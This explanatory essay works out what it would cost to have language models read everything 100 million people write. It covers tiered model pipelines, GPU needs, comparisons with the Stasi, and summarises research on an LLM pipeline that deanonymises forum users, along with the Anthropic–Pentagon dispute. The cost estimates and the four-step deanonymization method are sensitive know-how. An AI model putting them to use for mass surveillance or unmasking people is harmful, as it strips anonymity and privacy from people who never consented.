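Few people write 10,000 words a day, but many speak that much. The average person spoke about 16,000 words a day in 2005 and about 13,000 in 2018, according to the University of Arizona's *Do women talk more than men?* A transcript of 13,000 words is about 17,000 tokens, and reading that much from each person would cost about $63 million a year in total.

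People's output is hardly growing. UMKC's *Are We Talking Less Than We Used To?* describes an analysis of short recordings from more than 2,000 people aged 10 to 94, which found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by about 300 each year. Some of that speech has probably moved into text messages, so the total may be roughly flat. By contrast, traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter grew from roughly 10 trillion tokens a year to more than a trillion a day by late 2025, according to the software company Akka. *The Token Tax*, an article by an AI vendor, reports that Meta's employees used 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days, while the 100 million people in the example would produce 39 trillion.

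The cost of reading everything therefore changes differently for people and for AI:

cost after t years = cost today × (g ÷ r)ᵗ

Here g is the factor by which the amount of text grows each year, and r is the factor by which the price of a fixed level of AI ability falls each year. For people, g is close to 1. If r is 5, the bottom of the range in careful studies, the $47 million falls to $9.5 million after one year and $1.9 million after two. If the amount of text AI agents produce grows tenfold each year, the cost of reading all of it doubles every year at the same r. Cheaper inference can therefore make it much cheaper to monitor people without making it cheaper to monitor AI systems, because monitoring an AI system costs a fairly constant share of what the system costs to run.

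The contrast is weaker if AI writes on people's behalf. If assistants drafted ten times as much email as their users write now, reading everything would cost $470 million a year. But someone who wanted to know what people think could limit the reading to what people typed themselves.

### What would the system cost?

A small model would miss a lot, so a system would probably pass suspicious text to a better one. Sapunov (2026) lists prices for two of Google's Gemini models: $0.10 per million input tokens for the smallest and $1.25 for a stronger one. Google charges half as much for requests that don't need an immediate answer. The table gives the yearly cost for 100 million people.

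| Who reads the text | List price | Half price for work that can wait | List price after a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | $47 million | $24 million | $4.7 million |
| Small model, 1% passed on | $53 million | $27 million | $5.3 million |
| Small model, 5% passed on | $77 million | $39 million | $7.7 million |
| Stronger model reads everything | $593 million | $297 million | $59 million |

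Keeping a file on everyone would add little to the cost. Having the small model write a 200-token summary of each person's day would cost $2.9 million a year at $0.40 per million output tokens. Rereading each person's past year of summaries once a month would add about $9 million a year.

The computing would also be easy to hide. An H100 running at full capacity takes about 16 seconds to read a million tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model, so about 240 of them could keep up with all 100 million people. Renting them would cost about $6 million a year. Even if a real system needed several times as many, rules written for sites with hundreds of thousands of chips wouldn't cover it.

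Human readers would cost far more. At 250 words a minute, a person needs 39 minutes to read another person's text from one day, which costs $39 at $60 an hour. The model does it for about an eighth of a cent. Reading everything would take about 8 million people working eight hours a day, every day. New Savanna (2026) quotes a guest on Ezra Klein's podcast who recalled that a US intelligence agency had said it would need 8 million analysts to process what it collects in a year. The match is a coincidence, and the guest couldn't remember which agency, so the figure is only an anecdote.

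The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees at its height, in a country of about 16 million people. At the same ratio, a service covering 100 million people would need more than 550,000 employees, who would cost about $67 billion a year at $60 an hour. The small model would cost less than a thousandth of that. The two aren't equivalent, because the Stasi also spied abroad and made arrests, and its around 189,000 informants reported things that nobody had written down.

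Video is still expensive. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that processing one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, assuming 1,000 tokens per frame and the same $0.10 per million tokens. If prices fall 5-fold to 13-fold a year, the cost would drop to $47 million in two and a half to four years, as long as nobody installed many more cameras or processed more frames.

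### Can models work out who wrote something?

Reading text is only useful for surveillance if the model can interpret it. The best evidence on this comes from research on deanonymization, or finding the real person behind an anonymous account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers had a model summarize each user's posts and remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web.

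The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest, so 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work.

These people were unusually easy to find because they hadn't tried to hide. The researchers also tested the agent on redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which scientists described how they use AI. The agent gave 11 answers for the 33 scientists. By the researchers' own judgment, 9 were correct and 2 appeared to be wrong.

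For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues built a cheaper system that works in four steps:

1. A model extracts identifying details from each person's posts, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. The system turns each profile into a list of numbers and finds the profiles with the most similar lists.
3. A stronger model compares the best candidates and picks one or none.
4. The system scores its confidence in the match and discards weak ones.

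The system looked for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When the researchers set it so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, it found 45 percent of those people. Similarity search alone found 4 percent, and an older method that uses no language model found 0.1 percent. Most of the gain came from having a model reason about the candidates.

The share of people the system found fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90 percent accuracy, it found 68 percent among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would find about 27 percent among 100 million. The amount a person had written mattered more. In a separate test on Reddit film forums, the system linked the two sets of posts for 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both, and for 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

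In real searches, most accounts may have no match, and wrong names can then outnumber right ones, just as false alarms outnumber real cases when harm is rare. Lermen and colleagues report that even if only 1 account in 10,000 has a match, the system can find about 9 percent of the matches with 90 percent of its answers right. To do that, it would have to wrongly name fewer than about one in a million of the accounts without a match. The researchers tested only 5,000 such accounts, and even if the system made no errors on them, its true error rate could still be several in 10,000. At 6 in 10,000, fewer than 2 percent of the names it gave would be right. The result for rare matches is therefore much less certain than the others.

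### The dispute over surveillance of Americans

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out partly over this kind of analysis. The department wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

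In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on February 26, Anthropic's chief executive says the company supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" (Amodei, 2026). He argues that where such surveillance is legal, it is because "the law has not yet caught up" with AI. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a model can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

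Earlier that day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The department mainly objected to a supplier having a say in military decisions. Parnell said it would not let any company dictate the terms of those decisions (Salcedo (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). In a meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never have a veto over the department.

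Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what counts as mass surveillance and who decides. If all mass surveillance were plainly illegal, Anthropic's restriction on it would barely limit the Pentagon. But people briefed on the talks said the negotiations broke down over commercial data on Americans, such as location and browsing records, which the Pentagon wanted to be able to analyze. Buying such data is often legal, so "all lawful uses" could cover much of what Anthropic wanted to rule out.

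The military can reasonably object to depending on a supplier that might cut it off. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay agrees and says the Pentagon would have been entitled to buy from someone else, but condemns its attempt to punish Anthropic. On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

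OpenAI took a third approach and signed a contract with the department. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post from inside OpenAI, says that both sides understand the contract to rule out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially available data. The post relies more on this shared understanding, which would be hard for outsiders to check, than on the contract's exact wording.

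In August, the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorized work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. Both cases concern the government's treatment of Anthropic, so neither will settle how far the government may use AI to analyze data about Americans.

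A supplier's restrictions are also a weak barrier in practice. The California order records that Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts or enforce its usage policy by technical means. The government could also run an open-weight model, which Dwarkesh Patel expects to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028. The $0.10 models may already be good enough for reading text.

### The case for cheap review

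The same low prices could help governments read records they already hold but mostly ignore. According to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, American banks and other firms send about 4 million reports of suspicious transactions a year to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, which reads almost none of them. If each report is 5,000 tokens long, the small model could read a year's worth for $2,000 and the stronger one for $25,000.

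Public spending is an even better candidate. A stronger model could read a million government contracts of 50,000 tokens each for about $62,500 to look for inflated prices or companies that share an owner. These documents concern public money, so reading them intrudes little on private life, and an official can often clear up a false alarm with an explanation.

Cheap review could also help with reports of child sexual abuse material, because a model could put the most urgent ones first and spare human reviewers from looking at every image. But searching everybody's private messages for new cases requires the same access as political surveillance. A system that can already read every message may need little more than a new paragraph of instructions to look for dissent instead of child abuse.

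### What still limits surveillance

Access to the text matters more than the price of reading it. Many messaging services encrypt conversations so that even the company running the service can't read them. Where a company does hold readable messages, as most email providers do, the government usually needs a warrant for their contents. The Constitution protects some of the data Americans share with such companies, though the Dwarkesh Podcast essay says it protects none. A federal appeals court extended constitutional protection to the contents of email in 2010, and in 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone company records of a customer's past locations. The data that brokers sell are a larger gap in legal protection, and companies that already hold people's readable messages face none of these barriers.

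Public posts have no such protection. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk downloads and detect automated copying. They doubt that AI developers can block deanonymization, because each step looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking.

Accuracy is a harder problem at the scale of a population. If someone ran the Hacker News agent on 100 million accounts and it made mistakes at the same rate, it would name the wrong person 7.4 million times. A system that flagged 0.05 percent of 100 million innocent people each day would produce 50,000 daily false alarms. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take more than 500 people and cost about $91 million a year, nearly twice as much as the reading.

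A government that tolerates false accusations can skip the review and automate some punishments. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) describes Lao Duan, a Chinese man whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and couldn't repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognized his face at an intersection, and an electronic billboard displayed his face, name and ID number with a message that he was untrustworthy. People who expect such treatment may censor what they write, even if no official ever reads it.
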